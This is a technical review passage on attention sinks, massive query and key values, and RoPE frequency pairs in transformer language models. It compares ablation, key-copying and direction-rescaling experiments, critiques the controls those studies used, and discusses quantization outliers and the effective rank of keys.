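4. The third layer normalises the first token's vector, whose size now depends mostly on dimension 2533. Afterwards, that dimension is 263 times as large as the average one.
5. The matrix $W_K$ turns this lopsided vector into a key.

In the notation used here, the result is approximately

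$$k_{\text{sink}} \approx x_{2533}\,w$$

where $x_{2533}$ is the one large number left after normalisation, and $w$ is the column of $W_K$ that multiplies it. The sink's key is therefore close to a fixed column of weights, whatever the text says. Its largest dimension is the one where that column has its largest weight. The approximation isn't perfect. If the other 4,095 numbers are roughly normally distributed, dimension 2533 holds about 91 per cent of the vector's squared length, and the rest of the vector also affects the key.

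This chain explains why the sink's key always points in about the same direction, but not why one of its dimensions should dominate, since the 128 entries of the column $w$ could all be of similar size. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that sink keys typically lie in a subspace of only one or two dimensions, but those dimensions are directions that need not line up with individual entries of the key.

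An and colleagues provide better evidence of concentration in specific numbered dimensions. In the third layer of the same model, they found that the sink's high scores come from dimensions 58 and 122, where queries and keys align. These numbers differ by 64, half the size of the head, so in the usual layout they form one RoPE pair. This pair rotates slowly, taking about 26,500 tokens to complete a turn. If a query and the sink's key point the same way within the pair before rotation, the pair still contributes 88 per cent of its full amount at a distance of 2,048 tokens. Slow rotation would suit a sink, which has to receive attention from queries throughout the text.

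An and colleagues showed alignment, but they didn't zero these dimensions to test whether the sink needs them. If both members of the pair matter, an edit like Zero-K, which removes only the largest number, could leave the sink with much of its lead over other tokens.

To test the start of the chain, Li and colleagues tried to turn an ordinary token into a sink. They blocked the token at index 10 from attending to anything before it, and it became a new sink in both Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. In a second experiment, they moved the token's attention output $o$ away from the average value vector $\mu$:

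$$o' = \mu + \lambda\,(o-\mu) = \lambda o - (\lambda-1)\mu$$

Increasing $\lambda$ made the token a stronger sink, while multiplying its output by $\lambda$ didn't make it one. They conclude that high variance causes the sink and that length alone doesn't. But the two edits differ only by a fixed vector, $(\lambda-1)\mu$, as the right-hand side shows, so subtracting a large multiple of the average might be what activates neuron 7890. The masking experiment doesn't have this problem.

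Parts of the same chain appear in other models. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) finds that the sink in Qwen3-4B becomes prominent after layer 7, when the first token's residual vector also becomes much longer. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that, across seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98 per cent of tokens in the vocabulary produce massive activations when placed first in a text.

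Models can also form sinks in other ways. In that paper, replacing normalisation with a function that squashes each number separately cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 153 but raised the sink ratio from 46.0 to 61.0 per cent. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* reports that removing the sink's value vector can restore a sink even when massive activations are completely suppressed. A sink's key in another model therefore needn't come from one outlier dimension, so finding such a dimension in Llama-2-7B doesn't show that Zero-K would work in every model.

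### Larger heads have more sinks

In the same paper, Sun and colleagues tested how head size affects sinks. They trained Llama-style models from scratch on 100 billion tokens and counted a head as having a sink if some token in the first half of a 64-token text received more than 30 per cent of the head's attention on average.

| Dimensions per head | Heads with a sink, 32 heads per layer | Heads with a sink, 4,096 dimensions per layer | RoPE pairs that turn less than 90° in 4,096 tokens |
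|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.1% | 11.0% | 0 |
| 16 | 9.8% | 30.8% | 1 |
| 32 | 27.9% | 41.1% | 2 |
| 64 | 37.7% | 44.1% | 4 |
| 128 | 46.0% | 46.0% | 9 |

With 32 heads per layer, smaller heads also reduce total attention capacity and make predictions worse. Perplexity was 11.3 with 8 dimensions per head and 10.1 with 128. Sun and colleagues had found that poorly chosen training settings tend to reduce the number of sinks, so the models with smaller heads might have fewer sinks just because they are worse models. To control for this, the models in the third column have more heads when the heads are smaller, which keeps the total number of dimensions the same. The gap narrows but remains large.

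Sun and colleagues explain this by how much room a head has to separate the sink's key from other keys. But even an 8-dimensional head has room for one extra direction, so the share of its dimensions reserved for the sink may also matter. One direction is an eighth of a head that small but less than 1 per cent of a large one.

RoPE is another possible explanation, shown in the last column for the original frequency base of 10,000. In an 8-dimensional head, even the slowest pair turns by about 235 degrees over 4,096 tokens, the longest texts used in training, so no pair could attract similar queries at every distance, whereas larger heads have several that could. Training small heads with slower rotation would help to separate this explanation from lack of room.

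### Copying the sink's key to another token

Zero-K removes part of a key to test whether the token remains a sink. In a November 2026 study of vision-language models, Zhu and colleagues did the reverse and gave the sink's key to another token. They chose a token from the fixed part of the prompt, before the image and the question, and blocked attention to the original sink. The table shows the share of attention that the chosen token received from the end of the prompt, averaged over all heads in the last third of the layers and over 240 questions from the MMStar benchmark.

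| Model | Its own key and value | Sink's key only | Sink's value only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.06% | 42.3% | 0.01% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.10% | 76.4% | 0.09% | 43.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.51% | 15.0% | 0.63% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.03% | 3.0% | 0.07% | 26.3% |

Copying the sink's key to a different token raised the attention that token received at least 29-fold in every model, while copying the value left it below 1 per cent. The key is therefore enough to attract attention. The value still affects how much attention the token receives, because it changes what later layers receive. In Gemma, copying both attracted three times as much attention as copying only the key, but in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, copying both attracted less.

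The value also determined whether that attention harmed accuracy. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, copying only the key lowered accuracy by 35.0 percentage points on MMStar, from 64.6 per cent, and by 40.8 points on CV-Bench, from 78.3 per cent. Copying both the key and the value changed accuracy by about one point. This is probably because the sink's own value adds little to a head's output, while an ordinary value vector with three quarters of the attention overwhelms it. The comparison isn't exact, since the chosen token received less attention when both were copied. But it fits the simpler explanation of the accuracy lost under Zero-K, that attention leaving the sink brings in unwanted values.

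Copying the whole key doesn't show which part of it matters. An experimenter could copy only the largest dimension, or the largest RoPE pair, to test whether that part is sufficient.

### Rescaling the sink-key direction

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the direction of the sink's key matters in the keys of ordinary tokens. If $u$ is the sink's key divided by its length, each key $k$ has a component $(k\cdot u)\,u$ along that direction, and the edit multiplies this component by $\alpha$:

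$$k' = k + (\alpha-1)(k\cdot u)\,u, \qquad \Delta s = \frac{(\alpha-1)(k\cdot u)(q\cdot u)}{\sqrt d}$$

Most queries in these models point partly along $u$. For such a query, doubling the key's component along $u$ should raise the token's attention score if the component is positive and lower it if negative. The researchers tested this on one image token at a time, using 100 questions and editing the key in every layer from the one where the sink first appears onward. As a control, they changed the key by the same length in a random direction perpendicular to $u$. A value of 1 in the table means no change in attention.

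| Model | Positive component doubled | Random change, same tokens and heads | Negative component doubled | Random change, same tokens and heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 5.2 | 1.8 | 0.02 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8.6 | 1.2 | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.1 | 1.2 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9.6 | 1.3 | 0.13 | 1.05 |

In all four models, the sign of the component correctly predicted the average change in attention when the component was removed. Attention fell to between 0.7 and 3.3 per cent of its original level where the component was positive, and rose 2.7-fold to 9.9-fold where it was negative. The same patterns held for question tokens.

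The control shows that not every change of this size has the same effect. It is still a fairly weak comparison, because the queries line up better with the sink's key than with a random direction. The average absolute cosine similarity between the queries and the sink's key is 0.47 in LLaVA-OneVision-7B and 0.43 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. For a random direction in 128 dimensions it would be about 0.07, so an edit along the sink's key should change scores about six times as much.

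Changing the keys by the same length in the direction of the average query raised attention 15-fold to 64-fold, far more than doubling the sink component did. The sink-key direction is still notable because ordinary keys already have a component along it, and the sign of that component predicts how they respond.

The direction with the strongest effect on attention, however, was not the one that improved accuracy most. Shrinking every visible key's component along the sink's key raised mean accuracy on nine benchmarks by 4.6 percentage points in LLaVA-OneVision-7B and 3.6 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Shrinking along the average query direction raised it by 2.5 and 2.3 points, and shrinking along three random directions changed it by between −0.8 and +0.4. Shrinking along the direction in which keys vary most lowered accuracy by 11.1 and 5.0 points. The shrinking strength was the same for every direction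 within each model, so some directions might have done better at another strength.

### A direction edit or a coordinate edit?

The vision-language study has a better control than Zero-K, and its effects change gradually with the size of the edit. It also shows that the same direction matters in many keys, whereas Zero-K tests only one key. But it provides no evidence that a few specific dimensions cause the sink, because $u$ can have nonzero entries in all 128 coordinates. Applying the edit to the sink's own key wouldn't provide that evidence either. That key lies entirely along $u$, so removing that direction would leave a key of zeros, however many nonzero coordinates it had before.

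Zeroing one coordinate of the sink's key can test whether the sink's score depends on only a few coordinates. If the key and the queries were spread evenly over all the coordinates, zeroing one would remove only about 1 per cent of the score. The large effect of Zero-K therefore suggests that the sink's score depends heavily on one coordinate, whether or not the other keys' scores do too.

The two edits have similar effects when $u$ lies mostly along one coordinate. If its largest entry is 0.9, that coordinate holds 81 per cent of the key's squared length, and zeroing it removes most of the key. If all 128 entries are equally large, each coordinate holds 0.8 per cent, and a head could have a single sink direction without any special dimension. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) reports that, in a small artificial task, a model that needed a sink developed one dominant direction in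 its query-key matrix, while a model trained on a version where a sink was unnecessary did not. That direction could still involve every coordinate, so finding it doesn't establish that the sink depends on a special dimension.

A fairer version of Zero-K would zero the largest RoPE pair of the sink's key in all keys, then, as a control, zero each of the other 63 pairs in turn. A second control could remove from the sink's key a vector as long as its largest pair but spread across the other coordinates. If the sink disappeared when the largest pair was zeroed but persisted under both controls, the result would support a claim about those two coordinates as well as the direction they belong to.

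## Disrupting the largest query and key values

Zero-K edits the key of a single token. In the ICML 2025 study that defined massive values, Jin and colleagues edited the queries and keys of the whole prompt and measured which abilities the models lost. They conclude that massive values matter mainly for contextual knowledge, which is given in the prompt, and much less for parametric knowledge, which is learned in training.

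### The edit and its results

The paper counts a dimension as massive when its size over the whole text exceeds five times the head's average, but the edit simply replaces the largest number in each token's query and key. The replacement is the average of the entire query or key tensor, a single figure for all tokens, heads and dimensions. Ordinary mean ablation would use the dimension's own average. Positive and negative numbers largely cancel in an average over the whole tensor, so the replacement is probably close to zero.

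The researchers made the edit only while the model processed the prompt, not while it wrote its answer. They explain that editing during both stages "would compromise the model's fundamental language modeling capabilities". The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the edit. In the passkey task, the model must repeat a number hidden in filler text.

| Task | Gemma2-9B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
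|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 81.3 → 15.1 | 76.9 → 4.0 | 86.6 → 16.1 |
| AQuA-RAT, algebra with five options | 63.8 → 16.5 | 53.5 → 9.7 | 56.7 → 19.7 |
| Passkey, 128-token prompt | 100 → 2 | 100 → 9 | 100 → 9 |
| Passkey, 1,024-token prompt | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| IMDB, positive or negative review | 94.7 → 1.8 | 95.4 → 11.0 | 96.8 → 6.5 |
| Cities, true or false | 99.7 → 76.4 | 99.4 → 88.2 | 97.7 → 81.5 |
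| Sports, yes or no | 91.0 → 73.5 | 95.0 → 74.5 | 95.0 → 74.0 |
| Art, yes or no | 84.0 → 68.0 | 93.5 → 64.0 | 96.0 → 69.5 |

Replacing small numbers instead changed no score by more than 2.7 points. When the researchers replaced up to 20 of the smallest numbers in each vector in Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy stayed between 75 and 85 per cent on GSM8K and above 90 per cent on IMDB.

### Lost information or broken answers

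A model that had lost only the content of a film review could still guess and be right about half the time, but the edited models were right only 2 to 11 per cent of the time. All three models also scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing on AQuA-RAT. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 77 to 3 per cent on puzzles such as "A > B, B > C, what is the relation between A and C?", which offer three options. Scores this far below chance suggest that the models often gave no usable answer.

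In the sample outputs, one edited model repeated its instructions in garbled form, and another offered to help brainstorm a film. On IMDB, Llama3-8B's perplexity rose from 8.4 to 112.6. The share of distinct word pairs in Gemma's output fell from 0.81 to 0.09, so most of the text was repetition.

Lost context could still explain the broken output, because the instruction to answer "Positive" or "Negative" is itself part of the prompt. But broken output makes accuracy a poor measure of how much information the model retained from the review. A better measure would compare the probabilities of the two words at the end of the prompt, without having the model generate text. If the correct word were still more likely, the model would have retained the information.

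Accuracy also understates the damage on the factual tasks, because guessing scores 50 per cent on them. Averaged over all five factual tasks (the three in the table plus technology and celebrities), Llama3-8B fell from 95.1 to 74.9 per cent, losing 45 per cent of its margin over guessing. Gemma lost 38 per cent of its margin and Qwen 47 per cent. The damage to factual recall was large, though smaller than the damage to the other tasks.

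Editing only the prompt could also make longer answers worse. Models normally store the prompt's keys and reuse them while generating. If the stored keys are the edited ones, each new token's key keeps the large value that was removed from the prompt's keys. If that value adds 6 to every attention score, each generated token gets about 400 times more weight relative to each prompt token, and the model attends to its own answer instead of the question. A true-or-false answer can come from the first generated token, before this problem arises, but a passkey or a worked solution needs more tokens. Whether the problem arose here depends on where in the code the edit happens.

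The best evidence for Jin and colleagues' interpretation comes from a different test. They told models that geographical knowledge had changed and New York was now in the United Kingdom, then asked whether it was still a city in the United States. Unedited Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave the real-world answer about half the time, and both gave it clearly more often when their massive values were disrupted. Broken output can't easily explain this improvement, so the edit probably weakened the influence of the misleading sentence. The models still read some of the prompt, since they had to find out which city the question was about.

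### Other replacement values and the missing control

The researchers repeated the edit with other replacement values. Llama3-8B scored 4.0 per cent on GSM8K with the mean, 1.6 per cent with zero and 2.7 per cent with the minimum. Gemma2-9B scored between 14.3 and 15.2 per cent with the mean, zero, minimum or maximum. These results show that the damage isn't specific to one replacement value.

However, if the same dimension is largest in every key of a head and the edit comes after RoPE, every constant has the same effect, so the four versions would be nearly the same experiment.

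Editing queries and keys together also makes it impossible to attribute the damage to the keys. Where the same dimension is largest in both, zeroing it in either one would have the same effect as zeroing it in both. Where the largest dimensions differ, the edit removes one term from the score because of the key and another because of the query.

A larger problem is that the control edits are tiny. Suppose a key has 128 numbers, one of them just at the threshold for a massive value and the others normally distributed around zero. Zeroing the massive one moves the key about ten times as far as zeroing the 20 smallest together. (The published formulas rank numbers by signed value. Taken literally, they would select the most negative numbers for the control, which could be large, but the description suggests that the researchers meant small magnitudes.)

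David Africa added a random control in *Massive Activations in DroPE* (2026), a replication on Llama-2-7B. He zeroed every massive dimension in the queries and keys, about 1.1 per cent of the total, and compared this with zeroing the same number of random dimensions.

| Llama-2-7B | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.30 |
| Massive dimensions zeroed | 1,508.5 |
| Random dimensions zeroed, average of 10 draws | 1.31 |

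The gap is far too large to be due to chance in the random draws. The samples included passages from famous novels, so the text was unusually easy to predict, but that doesn't explain a thousandfold rise. Random dimensions rarely have a high norm, so the control can't establish Africa's conclusion that massive values matter specifically, "not just any high-norm dimensions".

Africa's task results also weaken the contrast between context and facts. Replacing the largest dimension in each head lowered accuracy on 200 statements about cities from 89.5 to 57.5 per cent, removing 81 per cent of the model's margin over guessing. Passkey retrieval fell from 100 per cent to zero.

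A size-matched control would be easy to build for massive values near the threshold. Zeroing one such value in a 128-dimension key removes as much squared length as zeroing about 27 ordinary values, so an experimenter could zero 27 random ordinary dimensions in every head instead. If the model could still do the passkey task, the massive dimensions would matter for more than their size.

Neither study measured attention patterns, so it is unknown how the edit causes the wrong answers. It may destroy attention sinks. Xiao and colleagues raised Llama-2-13B's perplexity by about the same proportion when they removed its access to the first four tokens. Measuring how much attention the first token receives before and after the edit would test this directly.

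### Why the large dimensions sit in slow RoPE pairs

In models with RoPE, massive dimensions have similar index numbers in many heads. They form two bands half a head apart, which matches the usual layout of RoPE pairs, and lie among the slowly rotating pairs. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, found the same pattern in Gemma 7B. They measured the average length of each pair's part of the queries and keys over ten Shakespeare quotations. These parts were much longer for the slow pairs than for the rest, while the value vectors, which RoPE doesn't rotate, showed no such pattern. *RoSA* (2025) also reports stronger activations in slow pairs and presents a fine-tuning method that concentrates training on them.

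Barbero and colleagues explain this by how quickly a match between query and key decays with distance. In the fastest pair, a match that raises the score at one distance may lower it three tokens further on, while a slow pair gives nearly the same score over hundreds of tokens. They therefore suspect that slow pairs carry meaning, which should count wherever a word appears. Some heads in Gemma instead use fast pairs to attend to the previous token, whatever it is, and they prove that a single head without position encoding can't do this reliably.

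*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) gives a rule for which pairs of dimensions can be useful. A pair that turns by $\theta$ per token can distinguish distances unambiguously only up to $\pi/\theta$ tokens, where it has made half a turn, so tasks that require distinguishing longer distances need slower pairs.

Training experiments support the idea that RoPE pushes models towards slow pairs. Chiang and Yogatama trained a single artificial attention head to look up values by their keys, once with RoPE and once without. With RoPE, the head learned small query and key numbers in the fast dimensions, and removing those dimensions hardly affected its loss. Without RoPE, neither effect appeared. Only RoPE differed between the two heads, so this is stronger causal evidence than a comparison of finished language models.

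Barbero and colleagues also trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models in which the slowest quarter of the pairs didn't rotate. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 4.441, slightly better than the 4.463 with ordinary RoPE. With no rotation in any pair, it was 4.859. The slowest pairs can evidently function without encoding position. The experiment removed only their rotation, so it doesn't show what would happen if the dimensions themselves were removed.

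Jin and colleagues compared already trained models and found the bands in every one they examined that uses RoPE, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Falcon. The bands were absent from GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Jamba, which don't use RoPE. They infer that RoPE causes the concentration. The models also differ in age, size and training data, but the match with RoPE is too consistent to dismiss.

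Concentration can occur without bands, though, since Sun and colleagues found concentrated contributions in GPT-2 Medium too. The numbering of that model's dimensions is arbitrary in each head, so the large ones have no reason to line up across heads even if every head has a few. RoPE therefore explains the positions of the large dimensions better than it explains why heads have them.

Africa's replication includes a version of Llama-2-7B that had some retraining after Gelberg and colleagues removed RoPE. The number of massive dimensions fell from about 1,475 to 901 in the queries, but only from 1,497 to 1,332 in the keys. Zeroing them raised perplexity from 1.49 to 22.7, a much smaller rise than in the original model. When Africa replaced the largest dimension in each head, passkey accuracy stayed at 60 per cent, though on only 20 prompts. A model can therefore keep many massive key dimensions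 without depending on them to retrieve information from its prompt.

(*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* uses "massive values" in its subtitle to mean massive activations, which it traces to normalisation and feed-forward weights in one layer.)

### Meaning or distance

*Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a different account, in which the large pairs adjust scores according to distance. Suppose a pair has nearly the same part $k$ in every key and the same part $q$ in every query. Its contribution to the score of a token $\Delta$ positions back is

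$$\frac{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert}{\sqrt d}\cos(\varphi+\Delta\theta)$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between $q$ and $k$ before rotation. This term contains nothing about the tokens themselves. If the pair doesn't complete a turn within the text, it can steadily raise or lower scores as distance grows. The paper presents this as one way that heads keep attending to a sink from every position.

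The account predicts that large pairs should be among those that rotate slowly. In Llama-2-7B, only 28 per cent of the pairs rotate slowly enough to qualify, but they include 95 per cent of the 1,242 pairs whose average length in the keys exceeds 6, and all 730 of those above 9. In Phi-1 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the corresponding slow pairs include at least 92 per cent of the large ones. A theory in which slow pairs carry meaning would predict the same, so these figures alone don't distinguish between the two. The paper also predicts a range for the angle $\varphi$, and most large pairs fall within or close to it, which the other theory gives no particular reason to expect.

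An offset of this kind could matter even over short distances. In a 128-dimension head, a pair of dimensions that rotates once every 4,096 tokens and has length 12 in both the query and the key can change its contribution to the attention score by up to 0.4 points over 20 tokens and 2.5 points over 128. Removing that contribution would change the ratio of two attention weights by a factor of at most 1.5 over 20 tokens and 12 over 128. This could help to explain why the edit harms performance less on short factual questions than on long film reviews, although it also badly harms performance on the inequality puzzles, which are short too.

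Replacing each large pair, before RoPE, with its own average over many tokens could distinguish the two accounts, because this would keep the offset but remove everything specific to a token. If the model could still retrieve passkeys, it would not need the token-specific content in the large pairs. Jin and colleagues instead used an overall average, which removes both the offset and the token-specific content.

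An example from Barbero and colleagues is consistent with either account. One head in Gemma attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and to the first token otherwise. They believe the fast pairs detect the apostrophe, while the strong band of slow pairs keeps attention on the first token otherwise.

### Slow is not the same as large

Some experiments select dimensions by speed. Chiang and Yogatama masked the 16 slowest dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B's retrieval heads, which fetch information from far back in a text. Accuracy fell from 60.5 to 13.8 per cent when the answer was in the first of 20 documents, but rose slightly, from 48.6 to 52.0 per cent, when it was in the last, nearest the question. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell to about 20 per cent wherever the answer was. The Llama result suggests that heads use slow dimensions more for retrieving distant text than nearby text.

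In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) repeated this kind of test with a random control. Bayram zeroed dimensions in the 30 strongest retrieval heads of OLMo-2-7B while the model had to find a random five-character passphrase in 4,096 tokens of text.

| Dimensions zeroed, of 128 | Recall, slowest dimensions | Recall, random dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
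| 16 | 0.885 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.175 | 0.98 |
| 48 | 0.115 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.070 | 0.375 |

Zeroing the 16 slowest dimensions in other heads of the same layers did no harm. Zeroing them in the retrieval heads raised perplexity on ordinary text by only 0.9 per cent. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same edit cut recall to 0.31 and raised perplexity by 10 per cent, so the damage was less specific to recall in that model. The random control zeroes the same number of dimensions but doesn't match their size. It also mostly zeroes only one dimension of a RoPE pair, whereas the targeted edit zeroes both.

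Bayram also zeroed the 16 dimensions with the highest "norm", meaning the largest weights in $W_Q$, and found no effect on recall. This does not necessarily contradict Jin and colleagues, because massive values are large numbers in the queries and keys themselves. In OLMo 2, those numbers also depend on query-key normalisation and its learned gains. In Qwen2.5, a learned bias can make a query dimension large even if its weights are small. Bayram also edited only 30 heads, and editing too few heads can hide a large effect. In Mistral-7B, zeroing slow dimensions in 31 per cent of the retrieval heads lowered recall by 0.005, while doing so in all of them lowered it by 0.69.

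In some heads, the fast pairs matter more than the slow ones. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) studied heads that attend a fixed number of tokens back. Removing the fastest third of the pairs weakened that pattern most, and removing the slowest third weakened it least.

### Outlier key channels in quantization

Large key dimensions also cause problems in quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Jin and colleagues compared three quantization methods on Llama3-8B. With GPTQ, accuracy on the two mathematics tasks fell to about 75 per cent of its original level, while factual recall held up. AWQ and SmoothQuant, which handle large activations specially, preserved performance on both kinds of task. The researchers take this as further evidence that massive values help models use contextual knowledge.

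The comparison is indirect because AWQ and SmoothQuant rescale the inputs and weights of a model's linear layers, not the computed queries and keys. The three methods also differ in other ways, and rounding errors have more chances to make the answer wrong in a long calculation than in a yes-or-no question.

KIVI is a method for storing keys and values in two bits per number. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* reports that KIVI's developers quantized keys separately for each channel, or dimension, because they found high-norm channels in the keys but not in the values. Two bits allow only four levels. If one number in a key is 99 and the others lie between 0 and 3, a scale shared by the whole key has levels at 0, 33, 66 and 99, so all the other numbers round to zero. With a separate scale for each dimension, a dimension with values between 0 and 3 can have levels at 0, 1, 2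 and 3.

A shared scale damages the ordinary dimensions, so the damage doesn't show that the large dimension carries information. A dimension with the same value in every key could cause the same damage, even though softmax would cancel its contribution.

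## What the results say about the geometry of keys

Researchers make three claims about keys that are easy to confuse, though any one of them can be true while the other two are false. The first is that keys vary in only a few directions, so their effective rank is low. The second is that a few coordinates are much larger than the rest, as with massive values. The third is that attention depends on only a few directions, meaning that removing those directions from every key changes the attention pattern and removing the others doesn't.

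For a single query, the claim about attention is trivially true, because its scores depend only on the part of each key that lies along that query. The claim is only interesting for all of a head's queries together. Take three made-up heads with four dimensions and no RoPE, and let $u$ be the direction that points equally along all four:

- In head A, the keys average zero. Their standard deviation is 10 along $u$ and 1 in the three directions perpendicular to it. The queries vary equally in those three directions and have no part along $u$.
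- In head B, the keys average (10, 0, 0, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The queries vary equally in all four directions.
- In head C, the keys average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Every query lies along $u$.

| Head | Key variance in the top direction | Squared length in the largest dimension | Directions that affect attention |
|---|---|---|---|
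| A | 97% | 25% | 3 of 4 |
| B | 25% | 97% | 4 of 4 |
| C | 25% | 25% | 1 of 4 |

Head A's keys have low effective rank, head B's keys have one large dimension, and head C's attention depends on one direction. In head A, the 3 per cent of key variance outside the top direction completely determines the attention pattern. If keys varied only in a few directions, attention could depend only on those directions, but real keys always vary somewhat in the others.

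### How many directions keys vary in

Singhania, Singh and colleagues (*Loki*, 2024) collected keys from 11 language models and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, to each head. In models with 128-dimension heads, about 80 directions accounted for 90 per cent of the variance on average, and the figures were similar on three collections of text. Early layers needed fewer directions, especially before RoPE was applied. *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity* (2026) reports that 50 to 60 of 128 directions account for the same share in Qwen3-0.6B, with keys needing slightly fewer than queries. Both results are well below 128 but still amount to dozens of directions.

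Other measures can give a much smaller number for the same keys. For example, a head with 128 dimensions might have a variance of 64 in one direction and 1 in each of the other 127. Here $\lambda_r$ is the variance in direction $r$, and $p_r$ is that direction's share of the summed standard deviations.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | $\sum\lambda_r / \max\lambda_r$ | 3.0 |
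| Participation ratio | $(\sum\lambda_r)^2 / \sum\lambda_r^2$ | 8.6 |
| Directions holding 90% of variance | count from the largest down | 109 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | $\exp(-\sum p_r\log p_r)$ | 119 |

*Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) finds a low stable rank in every layer of Llama 70B, slightly lower for queries and keys than for values. Its definition of stable rank doesn't subtract the average key, so the rank could also be low because all keys share a large constant, which softmax would cancel.

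The coordinates of a head without RoPE are arbitrary, so the head could attend in the same way with keys of a different effective rank. If the keys vary at least slightly in every direction, they can be rescaled to vary equally in all directions, and the opposite change to the queries keeps attention the same. In a head with RoPE, rescaling whole pairs of coordinates can also change the effective rank. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) avoids the problem by computing effective rank from the product of the query and key weights, which this rescaling doesn't affect.

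The key weights may use nearly all the available directions. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that the average effective rank of $W_K$ in GPT-2 small is close to the maximum of 64, though this entropy-based measure tends to give high values. Even so, if the keys vary mostly in a few directions, that probably comes more from the residual stream that $W_K$ takes as input than from $W_K$ itself.

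### Random and shuffled keys

*All Routes Lead to Collapse* (Balasubramanian, 2026) compares real keys with two kinds of artificial keys in nine GPT-2 and Pythia models. The table gives the share of key variance in the top eight directions, averaged over layers, for 128-token passages. For the Pythia models, it uses keys from before RoPE is applied.

| Model | Dimensions per head | Real | Shuffled | Gaussian |
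|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 64 | 0.774 | 0.514 | 0.294 |
| GPT-2 XL | 64 | 0.737 | 0.415 | 0.294 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.885 | 0.819 | 0.294 |
| Pythia-1B | 256 | 0.572 | 0.370 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 80 | 0.753 | 0.539 | 0.262 |

If the variance were spread evenly, eight of 64 directions would hold 0.125 of it. Gaussian keys reach 0.294 because, in a sample of only 128 tokens, some directions vary more than others by chance. Real keys exceed both comparisons in all nine models. In Pythia-160M, however, shuffling lowers the share only from 0.885 to 0.819. Shuffled keys there reproduce 89 per cent of the excess over the Gaussian level, compared with 27 per cent in GPT-2 XL. They still reproduce 51 to 66 per cent in the three largest Pythia models, although Balasubramanian writes that this caveat disappears at scale.

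It's unclear what the shuffle does. Balasubramanian describes it as permuting token positions within each passage, but reordering whole keys can't change how much they vary in any direction. The appendix makes the same point about graphs. The shuffled figures differ from the real ones, so the code probably does something else. If it shuffles each dimension separately, it preserves each dimension's variance but destroys the correlations between dimensions. The Pythia-160M result would then mean that a few numbered dimensions hold most of the variance.

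*SparK* (2025) reports that key dimensions are nearly uncorrelated. If that were true everywhere, the directions of greatest variation would be the individual dimensions that vary most. But Tong and colleagues reduced the error from deleting dimensions by accounting for correlations, so the correlations can't always be negligible.

RoPE roughly halved the share of variance in the top direction of the Pythia keys, but hardly changed the share in the top eight. Singhania and colleagues likewise found that in most models RoPE raises the number of directions needed to capture most of the variance in the keys. This is expected if much of the variation lies in a few of the pairs of dimensions that RoPE rotates, because rotating different tokens by different angles spreads variation along one line within a pair over the whole plane.

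Balasubramanian also compared 12-layer Pythia models trained from different random seeds. With different initial weights, the share in the top eight directions differed by at most 0.016, but the directions were far apart. This is partly expected, because each training run can end up with its own coordinates and order of heads. A list of important key directions from one run is therefore of little use in another.

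### Queries and keys during training

In *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry*, Gupta, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026) trained 36 small transformers to predict text one character at a time. They varied the depth, the random seed and how the query and key weights were initialized. Averaging over seeds left 54 traces of how a layer's participation ratio changed during training. The ratio rose for queries in 49 traces and fell for keys in 50, and the difference between queries and keys grew in all 54.

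The changes are modest. If the reported slopes are per epoch, queries gained about six dimensions on average over 45 epochs and keys lost about two, in layers with 256 dimensions. The researchers joined the keys of all four heads before measuring, so a fall in key dimensions could mean that the heads' keys became more alike, even if no single head's keys narrowed.

An experiment tested whether narrower keys cause sharper attention by changing the singular values of $W_K$ during training. One version reset these values to their starting levels every 100 steps. Another repeatedly shrank all but the largest 32 and then rescaled the matrix. The table gives averages over five seeds. Lower entropy means more concentrated attention.

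| Change during training | Validation loss | Attention entropy | Spread of scores | Effective rank of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.207 | 2.19 | 4.43 | 9.7 |
| Key singular values reset | 1.216 | 2.29 | 3.59 | 11.1 |
| Key singular values narrowed | 1.227 | 2.08 | 5.41 | 6.0 |
| Key weights frozen | 1.217 | 2.60 | 3.21 | 10.8 |
| Query weights frozen | 1.220 | 2.55 | 3.59 | 9.4 |

Narrowing the keys sharpened attention and resetting them softened it for every seed. This is good evidence that the singular values of $W_K$ affect attention, but not that the number of directions causes the effect, because narrowing also spread out the scores, which by itself sharpens softmax. Freezing the queries softened attention nearly as much as freezing the keys did, although the effective rank of the scores fell slightly. A better test would narrow the keys while holding the spread of the scores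 constant.

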